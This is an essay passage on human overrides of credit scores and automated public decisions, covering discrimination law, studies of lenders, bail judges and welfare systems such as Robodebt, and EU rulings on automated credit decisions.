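A lender can profit from its staff's overrides and still treat some applicants unfairly. For most of the twentieth century, American lenders openly turned people away because of their race, sex or marital status. Credit managers made some of these refusals on their own judgement and others under rules that gave them no choice.

### Refusals by judgement and by rule

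Credit managers often relied on credit bureaus for information about strangers. Early in the century, the bureaus' agents questioned neighbours and bartenders and passed on rumours without checking them. According to Herrine's *Credit Reporting's Vicious Cycles*, their reports reflected the prejudices of the time about race, class, sex and religion.

The manager then added his own impressions. Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022) describes him trying to judge whether an applicant was organised, mature and responsible. He could reject someone he suspected of being an alcoholic, or a woman because of her marital status. A prejudiced manager could easily present his prejudice as doubt about the applicant's character.

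Other refusals needed no judgement. Lenders required women to get a husband's permission to borrow, as Kiviat (2019) notes in *Credit Scoring in the United States*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, found automatic refusals of couples in mixed marriages. Poon also describes a Chicago bank that withdrew a type of credit account from customers when they reached 63.

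A bank turned down Mr Brown, a retired man in New Jersey, for a credit card he had been invited to apply for. He had a retirement income of over $14,000 a year, $50,000 in securities and an apartment he owned outright, and he owed $50 to an oil company. Almost any loan officer free to consider those figures would have approved him.

Mr Brown's case reached Congress because he could point to a policy. Applicants refused because a manager disliked them usually had no such evidence to send. The surviving complaints therefore probably overstate the share of refusals that came from rules, and they can't show whether rules or judgement excluded more people.

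### Points for race

Early point systems turned some of the same criteria into numbers. Household Finance, the personal loan company, tested a scoring guide that gave a white applicant seven points, an applicant of Spanish origin four and a Black applicant none. Its application form had a box marked "N/S", in which staff circled N for Negro or S for Spanish.

On Fair Isaac's usual scales, 20 points doubled the odds of repayment. If Household's scale was similar, the seven-point gap amounted to rating a Black applicant's odds about a fifth lower than those of a white applicant with the same answers. That was enough to decide close cases, such as that of Mr Reed, the invented applicant who missed a cut-off of 220 by five points.

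Household said that an outside company had developed the guide and that Household had stopped using it in 1970, before the Justice Department investigated. Poon identifies the company as Fair Isaac, which was willing to score race if race predicted repayment.

Fair Isaac also produced evidence that lenders did not need race to predict repayment. An executive at the lender Household said he felt that a Black man would not pay as well as a white man in the same circumstances. Earl Isaac's team built two scorecards from a large group of Household's customers, one with race and one without, and the results were practically identical. Robert Sanderson, who worked on the project, recalled that race predicted repayment if the lender knew nothing else, but added almost nothing to the customers' other answers.

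But the test, like Durand's samples, covered only people the lender had already accepted. If Household's staff had lent only to the strongest Black applicants, those borrowers could have repaid as well as white borrowers even if the executive had been right about applicants in general.

### Congress and individual treatment

In 1972 the National Commission on Consumer Finance, set up by Congress, recommended more competition and praised credit scoring. Following the economist Gary Becker, it reasoned that a lender that refuses a good customer out of prejudice loses money, and that a rival will gladly take the customer. Five of the six politicians on the commission dissented from parts of the report, and one complained that many of its findings were really the staff's.

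Becker's argument that competition drives out discrimination fails when discrimination is profitable. Some card issuers gave customers free life insurance to cover their debts, but the insurers covered only people under 65, so the issuers saved trouble and money by refusing everyone older. The argument also depends on at least one rival lender without the prejudice, which a Black applicant in a small town may not have found.

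The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 made it illegal for lenders to discriminate by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and protected people who had used their rights under consumer credit law.

Supporters wanted lenders to judge each applicant as an individual. Representative Leonor Sullivan said the 1974 version required lenders to judge people by their creditworthiness, "not as statistics of loss experience among a class of debtors". Taken literally, this would have ruled out scorecards, which judge applicants only by such statistics.

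The retailer Montgomery Ward, one of Fair Isaac's oldest customers, defended credit scoring. Its assistant credit manager told Congress that credit men had once practised "blackballing", refusing everyone in a suspect group. Ward's 26 scorecards each used about 12 facts, and no single fact could cause a refusal.

This is a good answer to blackballing, but it doesn't answer the complaint about Household. Sheldon Feldman of the FTC pointed out that, because of the points for race, one applicant could get credit while an otherwise identical one was turned down. Ward's made a better argument in a paper it submitted, which said that anyone could check a scorecard, unlike a credit manager's hunch, against the record of past accounts.

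At a Senate hearing in 1978, Bill Fair argued that lenders should be free to use any fact that helped to predict repayment. When Senator Levin asked whether that included race, Fair said it did, and he gave the same answer for religion, sex, age, marital status and ethnic origin. He said that without such facts, lenders would accept more people who went on to default. If Congress wanted lenders to accept more women or Black applicants, he argued, it should leave the scorecard unchanged and openly set a higher acceptance rate for them, which everybody could measure.

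Fair's argument about accuracy applies only when the banned fact improves predictions. In his own company's test for Household, race improved them very little, so banning it would have made almost no difference to accuracy. He also relied on records of past loans that prejudiced lenders had helped to create, and Poon argues that a scorecard reproduces any discrimination in the lending history behind it. His proposal for explicit targets was more candid than hiding a social policy inside a formula, but it would have required lenders to treat applicants differently by race just after Congress had forbidden it.

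### Why the law came to suit scores

Congress did not exempt scorecards, and it left the details to the Federal Reserve, whose Regulation B distinguishes scoring systems that are "demonstrably and statistically sound" from all other systems, which it calls judgmental. For a scoring system to qualify as sound, the lender has to check it against its own results often enough to show that it still predicts repayment.

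Regulation B treats credit scores and loan officers' judgement differently mainly on age. The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, from the Federal Reserve, allows a sound scoring system to give points for age if people aged 62 or over get at least as many as the most favoured younger group. A loan officer using judgement may consider age only where it bears on something specific, such as whether the applicant will retire before the loan ends. Neither the scoring system nor the officer may count race, sex or religion against anyone. If a lender combines a sound score with an officer's judgement, the score may still give points for age on the same terms.

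Scoring gained more from the way lenders had to defend themselves. In 1977 the Federal Reserve's rules adopted the "effects test" from employment law, under which a neutral practice could be illegal because of its results. It had three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a practice excludes a protected group disproportionately.
2. The lender shows that the practice is related to creditworthiness.
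3. The applicant can still win by showing that a less harmful practice would serve the lender equally well.

A lender with a scorecard has figures for the second step, while one that relies on the judgement of forty loan officers has very little to show. In 1976 a trade magazine, *Banking*, told banks that made many consumer loans without scoring to start scoring "fast, and well". Sanderson conceded to Poon that the Act had benefited Fair Isaac by pushing reluctant lenders into scoring. Lenders could still use judgement, though, because no law required scoring. The 1972 commission had opposed such a requirement because small lenders could not afford the analysis.

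### Approvals and prices

Mortgage lending offers an unusual chance to compare people with software, because most applications go through an automated underwriting system that does not use race before a lender makes the final decision. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2022), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential records from 2018 and 2019 that included the systems' recommendations. Lenders refused minority applicants more often, but credit scores, debts and other recorded risks explained most of the difference.

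The unexplained gap in refusal rates was one to two percentage points, and part of it reflected risks that the researchers could not observe directly. Among 100,000 minority applicants, that gap means 1,000 to 2,000 extra refusals, so the remaining bias could still affect many people. The study also covers only people who applied, so it misses anyone a loan officer discouraged from applying.

Lenders have more freedom over prices. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large government-sponsored buyers of mortgages, take on the risk of default when they guarantee a loan. They charge the lender a fee from a table based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The lender therefore pays the same for default risk on any two borrowers in the same cell of the table, so something else must explain a difference in their interest rates.

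Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and colleagues compared online lenders, which set prices by algorithm, with face-to-face lenders in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022). In a 2019 version, they found that Black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more interest than comparable borrowers when buying a home, or about $237 a year on a $300,000 loan. The gap was about 40 per cent smaller at the online lenders. The published version, however, found similar gaps at both kinds of lender for mortgages of this type. An algorithm can charge minority borrowers more without using race if it raises prices for people who are unlikely to shop around.

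A higher interest rate does not always mean a worse deal, since borrowers can pay more upfront for a lower rate. Bhutta and Hizmo (2021), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, found that these upfront payments offset the racial gap in interest rates. They studied government-insured mortgages, so their result may not hold for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee.

Car dealers had much more room to discriminate. A lender typically quoted the dealer an interest rate for the customer, and the dealer could add to it and keep part of the difference. Butler, Mayer and Weston (2023), in *Racial Disparities in the Auto Loan Market*, found that minority borrowers paid interest rates about 0.7 percentage points higher than white borrowers with similar credit. Minority borrowers also defaulted less often, the opposite of what we would expect if the higher rates reflected some hidden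 risk. The gap in rates shrank by nearly 60 per cent between 2013 and 2018, while federal regulators were pursuing lenders over dealer markups.

On this evidence, discretion now does more harm in setting prices than in approving loans, especially when the person setting the price gains from raising it and the customer can't see what others pay. Most of the difference in mortgage approvals between groups comes from criteria that lenders apply to everyone.

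### Equal scores and unequal approvals

A lender can apply the same credit score cutoff to everyone and still refuse one group far more often. Kiviat cites Federal Reserve figures from 2007 showing that 52 per cent of Black people, 30 per cent of Hispanic people and 16 per cent of white people were in the lowest fifth of credit scores. A lender that refused everyone in that fifth would turn away Black applicants at more than three times the rate of white applicants. This could happen even if people with the same score were equally likely to repay, whatever their race.

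The gap arises partly because missed payments depend on more than a borrower's habits. Suppose two women with the same wages both lose their jobs for two months. One has parents who cover her credit card bill, while the other misses two payments and her score falls. Her lower score may well reflect a higher risk of missing future payments, since she still has nobody to help her. Black Americans more often lack wealthy relatives and steady work, and lenders have more often sold them bad loans, so a score that accurately predicts individual risk will give them lower scores on average.

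Herrine argues that scores can widen the gap even when credit files are correct and the scores predict well, because lenders charge people with low scores more. On a $10,000 loan over four years, the monthly payment is about $235 at 6 per cent interest and $294 at 18 per cent. The woman who missed two payments might have to pay the extra $59 a month, which makes her more likely to fall behind again and to be charged even more for her next loan.

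An override could make lending fairer when a loan officer learns something that the score may not include, such as that an applicant missed payments because of a layoff and has been back at work for two years. But the officer also has to ask other applicants about their missed payments and believe them as readily.

### Comparing override rates

The OCC took the view in its 1997 bulletin on scoring that if a lender uses only the score, two applicants with different scores are not in the same position, so refusing one of them isn't unequal treatment. With an override, the lender relaxes its rule for one person and not for another, so the OCC told banks that examiners would "focus particularly on overrides". It has since withdrawn the bulletin, but the Federal Reserve's official commentary still includes a similar case. A lender breaks the law if it waives its standards for a white applicant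 but not for a minority applicant in a similar position, even if it does so unconsciously.

The invented bank received 1,000 applications in March and had a cut-off of 200. Suppose 800 of the applicants were white and 200 were Black. The table leaves out the 30 refusals that a policy rule required.

| Score and decision | White applicants | Overrides | Black applicants | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
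| Under 180, approved anyway | 180 | 2 (1.1%) | 70 | 0 |
| 180 to 199, approved anyway | 120 | 20 (16.7%) | 30 | 2 (6.7%) |
| 200 or more, refused anyway | 500 | 12 (2.4%) | 100 | 6 (6%) |

Among applicants below the cut-off, underwriters approved 7.3 per cent of white people and 2 per cent of Black people. Part of this gap arose because a larger share of Black applicants scored below 180, where underwriters rarely approve anyone. If underwriters had approved them at the white rate in each score band, they would have approved about six of the 100 Black applicants instead of two.

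The clearest comparison is in the 180–199 band. At the white rate, underwriters would have approved five of the 30 Black applicants there. Even at that rate, they would approve two or fewer by chance in about one month in ten, so an examiner shouldn't conclude much from March alone. If the same rates continued for a year, underwriters would approve 24 Black applicants in this band instead of the 60 expected at the white rate, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

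The examiner would then read the files. If most of the white applicants had got their loans because they were long-standing customers, the examiner would check whether underwriters had refused any Black applicants who had been with the bank just as long. Even if underwriters had treated long-standing customers of both races alike, the gap could still come from a time when the bank opened few accounts for Black people.

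Examiners can make this comparison most easily for mortgages, because most mortgage lenders must record applicants' race. Regulation B generally stops other consumer lenders from asking about it, so analysts have to estimate race from names and addresses, which makes small differences harder to detect.

### Reviewers of uncertain predictions

A lender can also use its model's uncertainty to decide which cases a person reviews. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this, mainly to see how they would fare under British discrimination law. In selective abstention, the software hides an uncertain prediction and the loan officer decides alone. In selective friction, the officer sees the prediction with a yellow flag marking it as uncertain.

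Both could affect minority applicants more often. If a lender has few or patchy records for a group, its model may be less certain about that group's applications. Under abstention, the lender would send more of the group's applicants to an officer working alone, who would then wait longer and depend more on which officer they got. Sargeant and colleagues prefer friction, partly because it keeps the same process for everyone.

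Overriding a flagged prediction can then either help or hurt the applicant. Suppose a recent immigrant's short credit history leads the model to predict, with low confidence, that she will default. An officer who sees that she has paid her rent on time for six years might approve her, correcting for the missing data. But if the model predicts with low confidence that she will repay, an officer might refuse her because of her accent, or because the flag makes him nervous. Sargeant and colleagues consider this case the most troubling, since she would have got the loan without the review.

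They doubt that officers would usually correct the model. They cite research by Angelova and colleagues as evidence that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour groups that already do well, while a small minority of reviewers beat the model. However, Angelova and colleagues studied judges' bail decisions, so their research is only indirect evidence about loan officers.

Their measure of uncertainty also suits lending poorly. It is highest when the model gives an applicant a 50 per cent chance of repaying. Mr Reed's lender needed about a 95 per cent chance to break even, so it would normally refuse such an applicant without much thought. Mr Reed, at about 94 per cent, was the close case, but he might not be flagged. A lender would do better to flag applicants near its cut-off and those who resemble few of its past borrowers.

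### The American rules at the end of 2026

In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the effects test from Regulation B, effective July 21. Under the rule, the Act does not allow claims of disparate impact, meaning disproportionate harm from a neutral policy. It is still illegal to treat applicants differently because of race or sex (disparate treatment) or to deliberately use a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race.

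The CFPB relied mainly on the wording of the Act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits and does not mention effects. The Federal Reserve had instead relied on committee reports from 1975 and 1976, in which Congress endorsed the effects test. The CFPB also worried that lenders would consider race when designing their policies in order to avoid being sued. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Critics said the test was especially important as lenders adopted artificial intelligence. The National Consumer Law Center said in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule substantially weakened protections for applicants.

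The change does not cover every loan. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages. The Federal Reserve also kept the power to make rules for many car dealers, and its separate version of Regulation B was still in the online federal code in July 2026 (eCFR, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*). The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims, so a court could still disagree with the CFPB.

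For credit cards and most personal loans, the regulation no longer supports applicants who object to a neutral scorecard because its results are unequal. Overrides can still be challenged, because waiving a rule for some people and not others can be disparate treatment. The revised commentary still warns that this could happen when lenders combine scores with individual discretion. A cautious lender therefore has a legal reason to cut back on overrides, including those that would help the woman who missed two payments after losing her job.

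## Does the banking record carry over to public offices?

A lender worried about its legal position can stop making exceptions, because nobody has a right to a loan. A public agency usually has less choice. Suppose Mrs Hall's shop fails and she claims income support. If she meets the legal conditions, the agency must pay her, even if it would rather save the money. If it refuses, it normally has to give reasons and let her appeal. Her bank could refuse her a loan simply because it expected to lose money on customers like her, and she could then try another bank, but no other agency would pay her benefit.

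The agency also learns less from its decisions than a bank does. A bank sees which loans go bad, though not which of the people it refused would have repaid. The agency may never find out that it paid someone who wasn't entitled, and if it wrongly refuses Mrs Hall, it learns of the mistake only if she appeals.

### Officials with too many cases

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of these decisions in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees, such as welfare workers and police officers, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits or penalties. Chang and Brewer (2022) point out that dense rules and clients' demands also constrain them. Lipsky thought the rules could not remove their discretion, partly because the officials never have enough time for all their cases.

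Suppose the official who gets Mrs Hall's claim has 60 claims to decide in a 30-hour week, and checking one properly takes an hour. He might approve people with complete papers straight away and send everyone else home to find more documents. Some of them will not come back, so disorganised people will get less help from his office, although no law requires this. Lipsky argued that such routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

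Bank managers took shortcuts too. Patterson's advice to give the bank the benefit of every doubt was harsh on some borrowers, but the bank was within its rights to follow it. An official who does the same for his agency will withhold money that people are legally entitled to.

### Student grants and traffic fines

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how software can remove this kind of discretion, using two Dutch agencies as examples. The student grants department had once worked much like a bank branch. Its officials knew many of the students, telephoned to ask how they were doing, and estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the department head saw a student arrive by car, he decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

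The department started using computers in the mid-1960s to store records and print decisions. Each step it automated forced it to standardise the step before, because a computer that prints decisions needs fixed categories of decision, and sorting people into fixed categories requires the same facts about everyone. By the early 1980s officials could only accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept. After a detailed new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person considered a student's case only if the student objected.

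Traffic fines changed more suddenly. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. After that, cameras photographed number plates and a central computer sent out fixed fines. Drivers could still appeal to the prosecutor, though few did, but the prosecutor could no longer reduce a fine because a traffic sign was missing.

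Bovens and Zouridis call the later stages screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. Lending went through similar ones.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides a case | An official | An official and a computer | A computer, unless the citizen objects |
| Student grants | Until the mid-1960s | Fully by 1986 | Emerging from about 1996 |
| Nearest equivalent in lending | A branch manager with an authority limit | An employee who types in answers and gets a pass, refer or fail | A score that decides alone |

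In their view, discretion moved to the people who design the system, because someone has to decide what a vague legal term means before a computer can apply it. For example, designers turned the rules on students' travel expenses into a formula, and an administrative court rejected the designers' interpretation.

Lenders' scorecards also moved power to people who never met an applicant. But an executive who lowers a cut-off score from 220 to 210 is exercising the bank's own power, while designers who misread a statute change the law for thousands of people without authority and perhaps without realising it. Their interpretation of a term such as "travel expenses" may also go unnoticed in the code, whereas a board can easily debate a single cut-off score. Bovens and Zouridis therefore wanted agencies to publish their decision rules, and wanted hardship clauses that would let officials respond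 to unjust results.

Groothuis and Svensson found that the legal quality of decisions improved when software fully supported them. Most errors occurred when the software covered only part of a case and officials relied on it too heavily. An agency that keeps a person in the process may therefore do worse than one that automates everything. However, this evidence concerns agencies that apply detailed if-then rules to very large numbers of people, so it may not apply to police work or teaching.

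### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, claimed back welfare payments. The Department of Human Services designed a system that got the law wrong, and kept its own staff too far from the cases to correct the error. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers to obtain evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the opening chapters of the commission's report.

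The department had long compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Each year its compliance officers had checked about 20,000 of the files with the biggest discrepancies, contacted the people concerned and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Robodebt was meant to cover about 867,000 possible overpayments, mostly without an officer's involvement. If someone did not reply or could not explain the difference, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period it covered.

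In an invented example, Ms Lee earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half. She correctly declares no income while on the benefit. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which the software averages to $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100, she now appears to have been overpaid by $450 in each of 13 fortnights. She gets a bill for $5,850 plus a 10 per cent penalty. The law based her benefit on what she actually earned each fortnight, so she owes nothing.

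Several people could have stopped this:

- Compliance officers had the skill to see the mistake, but few of them saw the cases. The department left their telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and told officers to send people back to the website.
- Ms Lee could have sent in payslips, but the department was asking about periods up to five years earlier, and its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact. If she logged on and confirmed that $26,000 was right, which it was, the software used her answer to raise the debt.
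- Lawyers at a second department, Social Services, warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. They could advise but not forbid, and the legal magazine LSJ notes that there is no evidence that the advice reached Human Services at the time.
- Ministers could have ended the scheme. In February 2015 a briefing told them that it would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to the Cabinet soon afterwards left out averaging and said, falsely, that the way of assessing income would not change. The commission thought that a later minister, Christian Porter, should at least have asked to see the legal advice, according to the Goulburn Post.
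- Members of the appeals tribunal did overrule the system. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions numerous decisions against averaging. Each one helped the person who had appealed, and the department went on averaging everyone else's income.

A bank that sorted its overrides by reason would soon have noticed how many shared the same one. But the department expected the Robodebt scheme to save over a billion dollars, and when frightened people paid debts they didn't owe, the payments looked like savings. Prime Minister Albanese put the number of victims at over 500,000, according to *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and it cost the government about A$565 million, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the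 heart of Robodebt* (2023).

Reviewing a case may still do little to change the result. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), the most that people who challenge newer automated assessments can win is another assessment by the same system.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch officials were much closer to the families they harmed, but they believed the law gave them no choice. Parents could claim an allowance for most of their childcare costs and had to pay the rest themselves. A parliamentary committee reported in *Unprecedented Injustice* (December 2020) that the tax authority had demanded back whole years of allowance over small errors and wrongly treated parents as fraudsters.

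Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The state pays €10,000, and she can prove that she paid €1,800 of the remaining €2,000. An official allowed to set a proportionate repayment might have asked for a few hundred euros back, but under the authority's all-or-nothing rule she owed the full €10,000.

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to help choose which claims staff checked by hand. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority had broken the law in its use of applicants' nationality, including in this model. Staff could in principle have cleared a parent the model had flagged, but Amnesty International later reported that they received no explanation of why the parent's score was high.

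Once officials found an error, they applied the all-or-nothing rule. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld that reading of the law for years. In October 2019 it reversed itself and ruled that the authority could weigh the consequences for the family. On this later reading, officials had had this discretion all along. Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's legal advisers, had written in 2017 that it had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

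The Barclays manager who never overrode a refusal knew he was allowed to, but he feared being blamed. Better incentives alone would not have solved the Dutch officials' problem, because the courts had told them that their rule was the law.

### Calls about children at risk

Some officials can still override automated scores. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers on a child-abuse hotline decide which reports the county should investigate. Since August 2016, software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. If the part of the score that estimates the risk of the county later taking the child into care is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

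For a time the software displayed wrong scores, mainly because database searches mistakenly returned zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what workers did. They used 11,802 reports from before and after the software arrived, leaving out those the county had to investigate anyway.

The workers did pay attention to the scores. They still investigated about 45 per cent of reports overall, but they investigated 71 per cent of those that deserved the high-risk flag, up from 58 per cent. They also noticed many of the errors in the scores. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the others. Social workers who then visited the investigated families offered services to more than half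 of those in the first group and only 15 per cent of those in the second.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers caught the errors because they had heard the call and could still open the original records, which showed the missing history. The workers had also learned the job before there was a score, so a worker hired today might not look as carefully. Because the corrected score can also be wrong about a child, the study mainly shows that workers could detect a broken calculation, and is weaker evidence that they can improve on a sound one.

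A fuller analysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), confirmed that workers overrode the software appropriately in most cases, but found that they relied on it slightly too much when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Racial and economic gaps in who was investigated were much smaller than if the software had decided alone.

### Bail

Judges who decide whether to release people before trial have done worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12 per cent of an algorithm's recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain.

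A bank that refuses the baker at 230 can't know whether he would have repaid, and the study likewise couldn't observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court or been arrested again. But the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released more people than others. Suppose one judge releases 80 per cent of defendants and 12 per cent of those released get into trouble, while another releases 90 per cent and 13 per cent of those get into trouble. Extending that trend suggests that about 14 per cent would get into trouble if a judge released everyone. Angelova and colleagues repeated this for people below each level of risk to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had released as many people as each judge did.

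At the same release rate, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more missed hearings and new arrests than the algorithm's would have, or 240 more for every 10,000 people released. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The version published in 2025 keeps the 90 per cent figure.

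The better judges used the algorithm's information the same way as the weaker ones, but made better use of facts it left out, such as mental illness, drug use and a defendant's finances. The weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They also became stricter with unrelated defendants after hearing a case in which somebody on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows their release rate falling by about 12 percentage points after such a case.

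All the judges usually decided from a written report, before the hearing and without speaking to the defendant. In that respect they were more like the car-loan underwriters, who also knew little beyond what was on a form, than like the call workers in Allegheny County.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Bail judges in that city may consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests, so it is fair to judge their overrides by those results. Sentencing has other aims. In the early 2000s Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent crimes, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges could ignore the recommendation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared similar people just on either side of the cut-off. Those who narrowly qualified for an alternative to prison were 6 percentage points less likely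 to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the people the score recommended for diversion. Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible offenders with others before and after the change and found no effect on total imprisonment and no reliable fall in reoffending.

Part of the explanation was age. Young people reoffend more, so they got high scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less to blame. The scores raised young defendants' chance of prison by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and would have raised it by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Measured by reoffending alone, many of these overrides were mistakes. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance would not accept that measure, much as the suppliers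 in the credit experiment might defend a late payment that came with a large order. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) raise the opposite worry, that scores may make officials care more about risk at the expense of their other duties.

Some of the leniency was harder to defend. In the courts that responded most to the scores, racial gaps in sentencing grew, partly because judges were more lenient to high-scoring white defendants than to Black defendants with the same score. The version published in 2024 still finds no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in imprisonment. It also reports that strict adherence would have put fewer people in prison overall but led to longer sentences for young defendants.

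### What public agencies can take from lending

Fear of blame seems to work similarly in courts and banks. Albright studied Kentucky judges who received recommendations in some bail cases and not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent, apparently because a mistake would then do the judge less harm. According to McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, this happened even though the risk predictions had not changed. The Midland manager likewise felt "protected" when a scored loan went bad. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and returned to normal soon after, with little change in missed hearings or new arrests.

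People who can override a rule also correct a bad one less often than one might hope. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes an American immigration detention tool that stopped recommending release in June 2017. Officers overrode its recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release.

A bank could use the bail study's method by assigning applicants to underwriters at random and estimating from the more lenient underwriters' loans how refused applicants would have repaid. The method would work less well for applicants below the cut-off score. The bail judges released 83 per cent of defendants, so the study had to extrapolate only a little to cover the rest. A bank that approves 15 per cent of its low scorers would be guessing how the other 85 per cent would have repaid.

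Limits on the number of overrides do not carry over to benefits. If an agency allowed only 20 overrides a month, as the invented bank did, it would have to refuse the twenty-first person its software wrongly rejected, although she had as much right to the money as the first. An agency can sensibly treat a high number of overrides as a warning about its rule, but it can't use a quota to reduce them.

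A public office also needs a substitute for repayment as a test of its decisions. Appeals are a poor one because they come from people who understand the decision and have the energy to fight it. It is better to re-examine decisions chosen at random, including those that nobody challenged. If an agency refuses 20,000 people a year, reopens 500 of the cases and finds 40 mistakes, it has probably refused about 1,600 people wrongly. A bank with that result could simply adjust its cut-off, but the agency would still owe money to about 1,560 people it had not yet found.

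## What do the law and this history ask of a person who can override?

If software rejects a loan application in the European Union, the applicant can usually ask for a human to review the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. An organisation may still decide this way if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their side of the case and contest the decision.

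### When the score is the decision

The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a lender can have an employee read the score and press a button, then say that a person made the decision. SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores, made a similar argument. A lender had refused a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When OQ asked about her score, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

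A court in Wiesbaden saw that OQ might not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have to explain a decision it hadn't made and the lender could not explain a score whose workings it didn't know. The court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, which held in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

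On this reading, what a lender's staff do in practice matters more than what its manual allows. The Barclays manager who could override a refusal but never dared to would not have made the decision himself. The judgment does not define how much reliance is too much. At the invented bank, staff approved 22 of the 150 applicants just below the cut-off and 2 of the 250 further down. A court would probably find that the bank drew strongly on the score for the second group, but could decide either way on the first.

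The ruling has the awkward side effect of putting the duty to justify the decision on SCHUFA, which doesn't lend. A reviewer there could correct OQ's record but not give her the loan.

### What an applicant may learn

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU ruled that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how (*Automated credit assessment*, press release, 2025). The court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result, and said that handing over the algorithm would not be enough.

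Mr Reed, for example, might learn that a department store account would have got him his loan. Fair Isaac's worry that applicants would then change their answers is still reasonable. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, gives the hypothetical example of a model that counts a finance app on someone's phone in their favour and a dating app against them. Anyone who knew this could install a finance app and delete their dating app. Under the ruling, a company that wants to protect a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

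### The AI Act's delayed rules

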